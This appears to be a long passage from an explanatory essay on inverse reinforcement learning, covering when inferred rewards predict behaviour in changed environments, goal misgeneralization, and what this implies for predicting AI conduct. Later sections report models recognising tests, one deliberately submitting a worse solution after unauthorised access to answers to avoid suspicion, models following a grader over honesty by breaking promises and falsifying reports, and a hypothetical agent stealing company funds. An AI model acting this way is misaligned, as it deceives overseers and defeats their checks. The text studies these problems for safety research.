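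Even without a test, an observer can repeat the calculation under several assumptions, as with the weights on damp, and report how much the answer changes.

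## Predicting behaviour after the environment changes

An observer who repeats a forecast under several assumptions about the reward sometimes gets the same answer each time. The forecast is then safe even though the reward is unknown. Economists call a prediction about changed conditions a counterfactual. As Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) explain in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, a counterfactual is identified when all the models that fit the data predict the same response. In IRL, this means that every reward in the feasible set gives the same forecast. This is Skalse and colleagues' test for harmless ambiguity, applied to forecasts.

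### The same record, opposite behaviour

Suppose the optimal demonstrator that always stays at Home starts at Door instead. The observer knows every reward except those for left and right. Here are two candidates for the larger of those two rewards, with the value of each choice.

| Best reward in Room, per step | Stay at Home | Go to Door | Turn back at Door | Open the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
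| 0.5 | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 9.72 | 9 | 10.8 |

An agent that starts at Home stays there under both rewards, so the two records are identical. An agent that starts at Door turns back under the first reward and opens the door under the second. This choice changes at a reward of 1 per step, but the record is consistent with any reward up to 1.235, so it does not identify what the agent will do at Door.

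Some forecasts from the same record are the same under every candidate reward, while others depend on which candidate is correct. If the discount factor falls to 0.8, the reward in Room would have to exceed 1.56 per step to draw the agent away from Home. Every candidate puts it below that, so the agent stays. If the discount factor rises to 0.99, the threshold falls to 1.02, and the agent leaves under the second candidate but not the first.

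### Which changes leave the ambiguity harmless

For an entropy-regularised agent whose choices the observer has seen in every state, the fitting rewards differ only by potential shaping, so it is possible to work out exactly what each change does. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two fitting rewards and $w$ the difference between their value functions. Then

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s').$$

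Now let the transition model become $\tilde p$ and the discount factor $\tilde\gamma$. Adding and subtracting one term gives

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Big[w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)w(s')\Big]+\Big[\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)w(s')-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)w(s')\Big].$$

The first bracket is potential shaping in the new environment, so it doesn't affect behaviour there. The second bracket acts like a bonus or penalty on the action, and its size depends on $w$, which the observer doesn't know.

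| Change | What remains of the ambiguity | Forecast identified? |
|---|---|---|
| New starting state | nothing | yes |
| Known amounts added to rewards | nothing | yes |
| Action removed | nothing | yes |
| Action added that is a mixture of old ones | nothing | yes |
| Action added with a payoff known in advance | $\gamma\sum p\,w-w(s)$ for the new action | generally no |
| New transitions | $\gamma\sum(\tilde p-p)\,w$ | generally no |
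| New discount factor | $(\tilde\gamma-\gamma)\sum p\,w$ | generally no |

A new starting state does not make the forecast fail here, because the observer already knows the policy in that state. The forecast for Door failed because the optimal demonstrator never made a choice there.

Removing an action doesn't change the transitions, rewards or discount factor of the remaining actions, so shaping the reward still doesn't affect the predicted behaviour. The earlier agent with a temperature of 0.5 opens the door on only 0.17% of its visits to Door. If someone removes the option of staying, every reward that fits its observed behaviour predicts that it will open the door about 90% of the time. The observer can predict this change without knowing how good Room is, because the agent's choices at Door show the combined value of opening the door and being in Room, relative to turning back.

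This requires equations for the reward rather than inequalities. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, even its complete policy is not enough to predict behaviour after the environment changes. For example, when staying is impossible, the agent opens the door if the reward in Room is 0.5 per step, but moves back and forth between Home and Door if it is −1. Both rewards fit the original policy.

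Behaviour is harder to predict when the transitions change. The earlier table gave three rewards that fit this agent's behaviour equally well. Suppose going from Home now leads straight into Room. Under the true reward, the agent now chooses to go on 0.03% of its visits to Home. Under the reward that gives every state a value of 0, it goes on 2.1% of visits, as before. Under the reward that makes Room worth 1,000, it always goes. The bonus appears only on the action whose destination changed, but it still makes the forecast useless.

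With a new discount factor, the bonus can differ between any two actions that lead to different places. Left and right both lead back to Room, so their bonuses are equal and the agent still goes left 73.1% of the time. The forecast for Door is not identified.

An added action is safe for prediction if its reward is a weighted average of the rewards for existing actions in that state and its transition probabilities are the same weighted average of theirs. For example, a coin toss between staying and going is safe if both are existing actions. A new action with a known payoff, such as zero, is not safe, because knowing that payoff doesn't determine the value of the state it leads to relative to the state it leaves.

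### Subsidies, taxes and farmland

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues reach similar conclusions for the agents that economists study. In each period, such an agent receives a random extra payoff for each action that the economist doesn't see. If these extra payoffs follow the usual distribution, the agent's choice probabilities match those of an entropy-regularised agent with a temperature of 1.

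To test a counterfactual, Kalouptsidi and colleagues pick a reference action $J$ and write the rewards for every other action as

$$r_a=(I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1}r_J+b_a,$$

where $b_a$ depends only on known quantities. Each choice of $r_J$ gives one fitting reward. They then express the agent's choices after the change as a function of $r_J$. If the function is constant, the counterfactual is identified, and the economist can often check this from the transition data alone.

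Economists had already shown that forecasts are safe when rewards change by known amounts and generally unsafe when transitions change. The 2021 paper also considers changes to the available actions and other changes to payoffs. It finds that forecasts are safe when an action is removed, although further conditions apply if this also removes some states. It also finds that forecasts are unsafe, except in special cases, when one group of agents is given another group's payoffs.

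In a model of firms entering and leaving a market, the predicted effect of a percentage subsidy can depend on which quantity the analyst fixes. The analyst has to fix the entry cost, the running cost or the scrap value that a firm receives on leaving, usually by setting one of them to zero. If the analyst sets running costs to zero, firms appear very profitable, and the estimated entry costs and scrap values must both be high to explain why more firms don't enter and stay. A subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost is then too large in the model, which predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to profit from it and so exaggerates the effect on turnover. If the analyst instead sets scrap values to zero, estimated entry costs may be negative, and the predicted effect can have the wrong sign. A subsidy of a fixed amount gives the same forecast under either convention, provided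 the amount is in units of reward. For a subsidy in money, the analyst also needs to know what money is worth to the firm.

The problem also appears with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) revisited Scott's (2013) model of American farmland, in which owners decide each year whether to plant crops. Scott had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used farmland resale prices to measure the owners' value functions, estimated these costs, and rejected the zeros. The two models gave the same forecast of how land use responds in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns, which is an identified counterfactual. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a fertiliser tax. Using resale prices requires its own assumptions about the land market, but whichever model is right, the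 disagreement shows that the convention of setting these costs to zero can by itself decide the sign of a forecast.

Restricting the form of the reward can make some of these forecasts identifiable. Many economists ask what would happen if prices or demand became more volatile, which is a change in transitions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most such forecasts in the literature are identified under the parametric form assumed for the reward, provided that form is correct. Forecasting how much better or worse off the agents will be requires more than predicting their behaviour correctly.

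### One new environment or all of them

With observations from two environments, an observer can ask whether they are enough for a particular third one. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for entropy-regularised agents. Let $M_{12}$ be the matrix from their rank test for the first two environments, and $M_{123}$ the corresponding matrix for all three. Every reward that fits the first two agents predicts the third agent's behaviour correctly if and only if

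$$\operatorname{rank}M_{123}=\operatorname{rank}M_{12}+|S|.$$

The third environment adds $|S|$ unknown values, and the condition means that its equations only determine those values. An observer would therefore learn nothing new about the reward by watching an agent there.

The earlier pair of environments that failed the identification test illustrates this. Going from Home leads to Door in one and straight into Room in the other. One change that is undetectable in this pair adds 10 to the values of Door and Room. If going from Home leads to Door or Room with equal probability in a third environment, the change remains undetectable, so the forecast is safe. If moving left from Room leads back to Home in the third environment, the change alters the agent's choice in Room, so the forecast is not safe.

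Rolland and colleagues found that the test often succeeds where identification fails. In their grid with changing wind, observing four agents was enough to predict optimal behaviour under other wind distributions. In their investment model, observing two companies whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict the behaviour of a company whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6. Observing behaviour at two discount factors is also enough to predict it at any third if some action's transition matrix commutes with every other action's. The edges of a grid slightly violate this condition, but the predictions still worked.

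Guaranteeing correct predictions for many environments at once requires much more. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) consider all transition models in a neighbourhood of the original, however small, and allow any limits on the agent's behaviour. They prove that all rewards that fit the observed behaviour lead to the same behaviour in these settings only if the observer knows the true reward up to a constant. Learning the reward this precisely from a single environment requires restricting the possible rewards, such as to combinations of listed features, where no combination imitates potential shaping or a penalty for breaking a limit.

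The same paper shows that an observer can wrongly predict how an agent will behave once a rule is lifted. An agent with a temperature of 1 chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Without restrictions, it takes the second 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a reward difference of 1.10 instead of 2, and predicts that the agent will still take the second action 75% of the time once the rule is lifted. Even an observer who knows about the rule can't recover the difference, because any difference above 1.10 would produce the same 75%.

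Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for rewards that may depend on the next state. If the transition probabilities of a state-action pair change, a reward that fits the data can have any average for that pair in the new environment. For example, suppose going from Home always led to Door, so the reward for arriving in Room that way had no effect on the data. If going now leads to Room once in a hundred times, a reward that fits the data could assign 5,000 to that arrival, which adds 50 to the average reward for going. The result holds for every data source that reveals no more than the Q-function, but it doesn't hold if the reward depends only on the state and action.

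### Near misses

These theorems require exact agreement, but a forecaster usually wants to know how wrong the answer could be. The bracket left over by a change in transitions gives a first estimate. Suppose the wind diverts the agent from Door to Room on 1% of its attempts to go. The unwanted bonus is then $0.9\times0.01\times[w(\text{Room})-w(\text{Door})]$. If the observer is confident that the bracketed difference is at most 10, the bonus is at most 0.09 each time, and an agent trained on the inferred reward loses at most 0.9 in total. If the difference could be 1,000, the bonus could be 9. A small change in the environment is therefore safe only when the error in the inferred values is bounded.

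Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's follow-up, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), measures how well two environments complement each other. In each environment, the reward changes that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged form a flat space, like a plane through the origin. The two spaces are compared using principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to more dimensions. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward changes behaviour in neither environment. The second is smaller the closer some other change comes to leaving behaviour unchanged in both. The larger the second angle, the better the recovered reward transfers to a new environment. Two similar transition models always have small angles, so observing the agent in both helps little, as with two nearly equal discount factors.

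*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing the environments in which to observe a demonstrator. It assumes that the demonstrator is entropy-regularised with a known temperature, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner has a fixed list of environments with different transition models. It first observes the demonstrator in each environment in turn until its estimate of the weights is reliable, then picks the environment that would reveal most about the weights that remain uncertain.

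To measure this, Villin and colleagues calculate how strongly the demonstrator's policy in each environment responds to a small change in the weights. After $n$ rounds, the largest loss in any listed environment is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of how many environments are listed. Unlisted environments have an additional error that more data can't remove, because behaviour there may depend on weights that can't be inferred from the listed ones. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

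### When a new learner meets an old reward

A forecast can fail even if the environment stays the same, because a new agent may visit states that the old one didn't. In an early example, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward from images of an expert's transitions in simple grids and Atari games. In one grid, the learned function closely matched the true reward on the training transitions but gave very different values in a changed version of the grid. It would have led an agent towards an object that destroyed the goal.

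*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested learned rewards by using the finished rewards to train new agents from scratch. Researchers had mostly judged rewards learned from human preferences by the agent trained alongside them. Because that agent and the reward develop together, the reward may never be tested on a learner that explores differently. In small tabular environments and simulated control tasks, some rewards failed when used to train new agents. How badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and on which trajectories were in the training data.

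Later results were mostly better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test with faulty rewards that feedback had corrected. New agents with different random seeds achieved near-optimal results in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps, which means the repaired reward was reliable only for agents that optimise it about as hard as the original agent did.

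These experiments show the same problem, that a reward fitted where there are data may be unreliable elsewhere. But none of them inferred rewards from a demonstrator's choices, so they don't measure how often IRL fails.

### When the environment is another agent

Someone who interacts with the demonstrator changes the demonstrator's environment when they change their own behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and an entropy-regularised follower responds. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward to choose a better policy.

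Suppose rangers visit a waterhole on half of all nights. A poacher who goes there gains $v$, minus a penalty $c$ if the rangers are present, and gains nothing by going elsewhere. However many of the poacher's choices the rangers observe under this schedule, they can infer only the average payoff, $v-0.5c$. This average is 1 for a poacher with $v=1$ who doesn't care about rangers ($c=0$), and also for one with $v=2$ and $c=2$. With a temperature of 1, both go to the waterhole 73% of the time. If the rangers start visiting every night, the first poacher still goes 73% of the time, but the second goes only 50% of the time.

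Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, whatever single policy the leader uses to collect data, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below some fixed amount with probability above one half, even with unlimited observations. If the leader instead varies its policy and chooses informative ones, the loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ responses, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many observations, whereas it takes about twice as many under the bound of Villin and colleagues. Near an optimum, a small mistake about the reward increases the loss of an agent pursuing that same reward only in proportion to the square of the mistake. The leader has a different goal from the follower, so mistakes about the follower's response can increase the leader's loss in direct proportion.

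The main experiment simulates patrols in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using recorded elephant movements. The park has 23 accessible locations, and the rangers choose from 23 patrol schedules. The learner knows which three features determine the poachers' reward but not their weights. After up to 1,600 observed poacher choices, Bergerault and colleagues tested the learned reward on ten new objectives for the rangers, such as protecting different priority areas. They repeated the whole experiment 50 times. On the original objective, choosing patrols actively did about as well as the best method that observed a fixed expert patrol, and on the new objectives it did better. The simulated poachers follow the model that the learner assumes, so the experiment compares ways of choosing patrols but does not test that model. The theory covers only single simultaneous choices, not games in which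 players move through a series of states.

### Range, average or no forecast

When the data do not identify a forecast, the forecaster can report every answer allowed by the rewards that fit the data. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues take this approach in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, since only a narrow set of counterfactuals in these models has a single answer. A related working paper, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, shows that the possible values of a single number, such as a policy's average effect on welfare, form an interval whose ends a computer can find by optimisation.

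A range of forecasts can be informative even when the reward is very uncertain. In the version of the Home example where going leads straight into Room, the three fitting rewards gave forecasts from 0.03% to 100%. If the forecaster knows the rewards for staying, going and turning back, and assumes that Room is worth between 0 and 8 in total, the chance of going is at most 0.4%. Anyone who doubts the assumption can see how it affected the forecast and try a different one. For the optimal agent placed at Door, the range includes both turning back and opening the door, so it doesn't show which the agent will do.

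Averaging the rewards that fit the observed behaviour always gives one answer, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends it for a machine that has to act in a new environment with no further information. The paper argues that choosing any one of these rewards is too optimistic, and that preparing for the worst one can be too cautious. Total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the smallest average loss over a set of rewards is the best policy for their average, or centroid.

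The average reward, or centroid, depends on how one weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They propose limiting values and advantages instead, which gives each deterministic policy equal weight. With this weighting and an optimal demonstrator, the rescaled centroid gives 1 to the demonstrator's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there. In an unvisited state, their algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

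In the Home example, the averaged reward is 1 for staying, 0 for going, and 0.5 for every action at Door and in Room. At Door, turning back is worth 9.5 and opening the door 5, so an agent maximising the averaged reward returns to Home. In Room, the agent is indifferent between left and right. For the entropy-regularised agent, the centroid is the logarithm of the policy, and this logarithm is proportional to the earlier reward that gives every state a value of 0. When going leads straight into Room, the centroid predicts that the agent will choose to go on 2.1% of its visits to Home, about 70 times the true figure.

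Simulations by Lazzati and Metelli show the same tendency to copy. In a ten-by-ten grid, the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the new grid, each directional action moved the agent the opposite way. The policy from the averaged reward was close to the one that best reproduced the demonstrator's original mix of states and actions. Lazzati and Metelli compared it with this copying policy, not with what a demonstrator with a known reward would do, so the simulations don't show whether averaging predicts behaviour well.

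Averaging is easier to justify for choosing an action than for predicting one. Suppose a machine at Door has to act for the demonstrator, and Room's best reward could be anything from −1 to 1.235 per step. Turning back loses at most 2.1 compared with the better choice, while opening the door could lose 18. Turning back is therefore the sensible choice, but that is no reason to expect the demonstrator, who knows what is in Room, to do the same.

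A forecaster could instead turn the average into a probability. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is about a 10% chance that Room's reward is more than 1, in which case the demonstrator opens the door. The chance is 19% if the range starts at 0, and 2% if it starts at −10. The record sets no lower limit, so the probability depends on the limit the forecaster chooses. A forecaster with real information about similar agents can justify that choice, and should then report the limit with the probability. Without that information, the range is the better answer.

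The remaining option is to make no forecast. This suits the question of whether the optimal demonstrator would go left or right in Room, because the range covers every possibility and the average of 50% reflects only the symmetry of the prior. But a forecaster who abstained whenever the reward was ambiguous would lose good predictions, such as the 90% chance of opening the door once staying is impossible. A forecaster who abstains on one question can still say what observation would help answer it. If someone placed the optimal demonstrator at Door once and it turned back, the observer would know that the reward in Room is at most 1 per step. If it opened the door, the reward in Room would have to be between 1 and 1.235 per step, and the observer could then watch which way it went.

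## What the results imply for predicting AI conduct

An observer can find out what the demonstrator would do at Door by putting it there. AI developers can do much the same with their systems, but some situations are too dangerous to try. Nobody would hand a system a company's bank account just to see whether it steals. People who have to decide whether to grant such access usually look at how the system has behaved so far. The results on identifiability suggest an argument that this is not enough:

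1. People have observed the system only in situations that limited its options.
2. Many reward functions fit what it did there.
3. Some of those reward functions lead to different choices once the system has options it never had before.
4. Its record therefore doesn't settle by itself what it would do with those options.

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills, up to $100 at a time. It gets a reward of 10 for paying a bill correctly, or $k$ for each dollar it diverts instead, and it always maximizes its reward from the current payment. If it has always paid correctly, including $100 bills, $k$ is at most 0.1. If the company then raises the limit to $1 million, the agent will divert a payment of that size if $k$ is above 0.00001. Its record is consistent with both $k = 0$, in which case it will keep paying correctly, and $k = 0.05$, in which case it will steal the money.

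Randomness in the agent's choices would help an observer only a little. With a temperature of 1 and $k=0$, the agent diverts a $100 payment about once in 22,000 times. With $k=0.00002$, it diverts $1 million almost every time but diverts $100 only 0.2% more often than with $k=0$. An observer would need about 22 billion recorded $100 payments to tell these two agents apart with reasonable confidence, even knowing the temperature and the reward for paying.

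Rewards that fit an agent's observed behaviour can still give the same prediction after a change, as they did when an option was removed from an entropy-regularised agent. But a new power usually lets the agent reach states that its old options didn't lead to, and then the predictions generally differ.

### Goals that coincide in training

The argument matters because learning systems may not acquire the goal their designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of each level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and moving right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles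 skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A third agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

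Langosco and colleagues compare the ambiguity about the CoinRun agent's goal to the kind that Amin and Singh's experimenter can remove by choosing a better environment. Anyone who watched the agent only in training levels could have inferred that its goal was to reach the coin or that it was to move right. Moving the coin ruled out the first goal, but each level ended in a wall, so the agent might have been trying to reach the wall. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept moving right in all 114 trials.

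In these experiments, the designers knew the training reward exactly but couldn't predict from it what the agent would pursue elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same optimal policies in all the training conditions, and proves the general point that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof doesn't establish which objective the agent will acquire, or how likely it is to be the wrong one. The agents of Langosco and colleagues were small networks in games arranged to make two goals coincide, so the experiments show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

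### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers can test how a system handles dangerous options before real use, for example by giving it control of a simulated bank account presented as real. This is the most direct way to challenge the claim that people have seen the system only with limited options, and it works well if the system can't distinguish the simulation from a real account.

If the system can tell a test from real use, the two are different states, because a state includes everything the agent can consider when it chooses. The recordings then show only how the system behaves with simulated accounts, since the recorded policy never visits states with the real account. The observer can still assume that the system treats the two kinds of account alike, but the recordings can't confirm it.

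Simulations can fail to reveal how an agent would act in real use even if the agent only suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent gains 1 from a forbidden action if the situation is real and loses 9 if it is a test. It takes the action only when it thinks the chance of a test is below 10%. If it puts the chance above 10% in every simulation, it passes them all, and so does an agent with no interest in the forbidden action. To tell these two agents apart, the tester needs simulations that look as real to them as real use does.

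*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects recent evidence from system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

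These findings show that models can represent whether someone is grading or checking their work, and sometimes act on it. The findings don't measure how reliably a model distinguishes tests from deployment. Højmark and colleagues saw test recognition more directly when they told models in the prompt what a grader and the users each wanted. In one of the transcripts they selected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between these preferences as a test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

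A model that can distinguish tests from real use may still behave the same way in both. Developers can partly check this by monitoring real use, which adds real situations to the recorded data. But if the model can also distinguish monitored from unmonitored use, its unmonitored behaviour stays outside the support of that data, however long the monitoring lasts.

### Whether a language model has a reward function

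The argument so far has assumed that an AI system has a reward function to infer. A language model always has one in a trivial sense. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). A language model ordinarily gives every token some positive probability, so the theorem of Cao and colleagues implies that some reward fits its policy exactly. The logarithm of each token's probability is one such reward. But this reward only restates the policy, so an observer can't find its value for a choice in a new situation without already knowing how likely the model is to make that choice.

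A more useful question is whether some simpler reward predicts what the model does. There is one reason to expect so. Developers often train a model to maximise a reward $R$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training reaches the optimum for a prompt $p$, the argument used for the entropy-regularised agent gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(o\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid p)}=R(p,o)-c(p)$$

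for every answer $o$, where $c(p)$ depends only on the prompt. Someone with access to both versions could therefore calculate how much more reward one answer earned than another. The unknown $c(p)$ prevents comparisons between prompts, much as Room's unknown value did between states. For prompts unlike those in training, nothing pushed the model towards the optimum, so the formula need not hold at all.

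Other assumptions fit less well. The rule for adding a token is simple and known, but an agent that uses software tools also gets replies from websites and people. Its behaviour depends on the replies it expects, so an observer may be unable to predict it even with a known reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) analyses an AI that maximises a known utility and whose expectations are exactly right in the environment where people observed it.

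In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Among the 40% of patients with a particular blood pressure reading, A always works and B works half the time. A second drug then gives every patient that reading. For the original 40%, choosing A over B adds 0.2 to the overall success rate. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what either treatment does at the new reading, so the AI could believe that choosing A adds anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The total could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove that the observer can't rule out any choice if the AI learns that something has changed but not how.

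The reward may also vary with context. Højmark and colleagues treat the tendency to please a grader as one that a model may have on coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. One can always define a reward that depends on the context, but then behaviour in one context may reveal nothing about another. It can also be unclear where in a network to look for the goal. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated the value of states. The value component rated standing next to the wall highest, but the action component made the agent run straight through it.

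Most of the argument still applies if no simple reward describes a system, because many policies fit the observer's record and the observer needs some reason to prefer one of them in new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports this, since uncertainty about how a system turns rewards into actions adds to the possible explanations. A forecaster might do better by ignoring rewards and assuming that the system will act as it did in similar situations. That is often reasonable, but the forecaster must judge which situations are similar. The yellow gem and the red line, for example, each resembled the training goal in one respect.

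### Inferring rewards from text

Joselowitz and colleagues applied IRL directly to two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which they had trained to write less toxic text. They treated the models' output as demonstrations and fitted a reward that was a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of a text. Using the recovered rewards to classify text as toxic or non-toxic gave 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

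The fitting took 60 rounds, each of which produced a candidate reward. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards performed about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) above 0.80. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because engineers can pick the reward that suits their purpose. That makes sense for training another model. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, imitating a demonstrator doesn't require inferring its real preferences, but understanding its motives does.

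Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, measured the ambiguity using a probability distribution over the weights. They calculated the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which falls as fewer rewards remain plausible. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, it was −196 with a single round of inference and −897 with a sequence of rounds that each started from the previous result. The two methods were similarly accurate. The model represents text with 2,048 numbers, so if each has its own weight, the variance of a typical weight was only about 29% lower with the sequence of rounds.

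The reduction was still useful. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from the first of five rounds, the model avoided toxic words by writing repetitive, broken text. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did, without this side effect.

Uncertainty about the reward also grew with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989, so high uncertainty can be a sign that an inferred reward is unreliable. Part of that correlation would appear with any data, because the variance of a weighted sum tends to grow as the features get larger. But uncertainty may stay low for a new kind of choice if its representation resembles those in the training data.

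Bou and colleagues treat each answer, about 20 tokens long, as a single decision with no later consequences. This assumption removes the ambiguity between immediate reward and future value, but it suits short answers much better than an agent that works for days. *Learning from Failures* (2025) observes that IRL methods for language models have the same ambiguity as IRL in general, and uses cases where they fail as constraints to rule out more rewards. All this work helps show how a model scores the kind of text it already writes. Nobody has used it to predict what a model would do with a power it had never had and then checked the prediction.

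### Giving models opposite beliefs about the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader acts like one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues separated these two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. From the documents, one copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Then they compared how often each copy showed the behaviour $f$:

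$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The first term is the rate when the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ doesn't, and the second is the rate when their preferences are swapped. A positive difference means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over $D$'s. The documents have to describe both parties' preferences, because a model that is told only the grader's preference may infer that users share it, as happened in preliminary experiments.

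To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and can finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

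| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. A task about falsifying reports gave a similar result. On harmless matters of coding style, the model also followed the grader's preference more as training went on. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

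In IRL terms, the documents act as a second environment. The model's motives stay the same, but a different action now leads to the grader's approval, so its choice shows which motive is stronger. This inference holds only if the documents change nothing but the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the models broadly before and after. They suspect that the documents made honesty more salient, since both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than the original. The o3 results also come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and a more capable model might notice that someone had implanted its beliefs.

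This experiment provides strong evidence about how these models resolved one conflict, which observing their ordinary behaviour couldn't have provided. It is weaker evidence about how they would choose among new options. A motive to win a grader's approval gives a model no guidance when there is no grader, so its behaviour then depends on its other motives, which the experiment didn't measure.

### What other evidence adds

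Varied test environments can rule out many rewards. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. A set of environments that meets the rank conditions can identify the reward up to a constant, and Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an AI in more environments gives tighter bounds on its choices elsewhere. These results apply only if the tests vary whatever will differ in real use and the system has the same goals in testing and real use.

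Training environments can also affect which goal an agent learns. Suppose one level in a thousand separates the coin from the right-hand end. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, which an approximate training method may not correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes judging an agent by its largest shortfall in any level instead. It proves that approximate training on average reward can produce the wrong goal, and that approximately minimizing the largest shortfall can't if some training levels separate the goals. Practical methods didn't always find the policy the theory calls for.

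If small and large choices share features, a tester can learn about dangerous options without offering them. The company in the payment example could leave the limit at $100 and cut the reward for paying correctly from 10 to 0.001. If the agent still pays, $k$ is at most 0.00001, and the agent would also pay with $1 million at stake and the original reward. This prediction assumes that the agent values the millionth dollar as much as the first. But $1 million might buy something that $100 can't, such as enough computing power for the agent to run copies of itself, and the tests can't identify the weight on a feature that never appeared in them.

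A tester may not need to infer the reward at all. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short test of whether a robot's policy is optimal under a person's reward $R$. A robot with reward $R'$ is certain to meet this standard if every policy that is optimal for $R'$ is also optimal for $R$:

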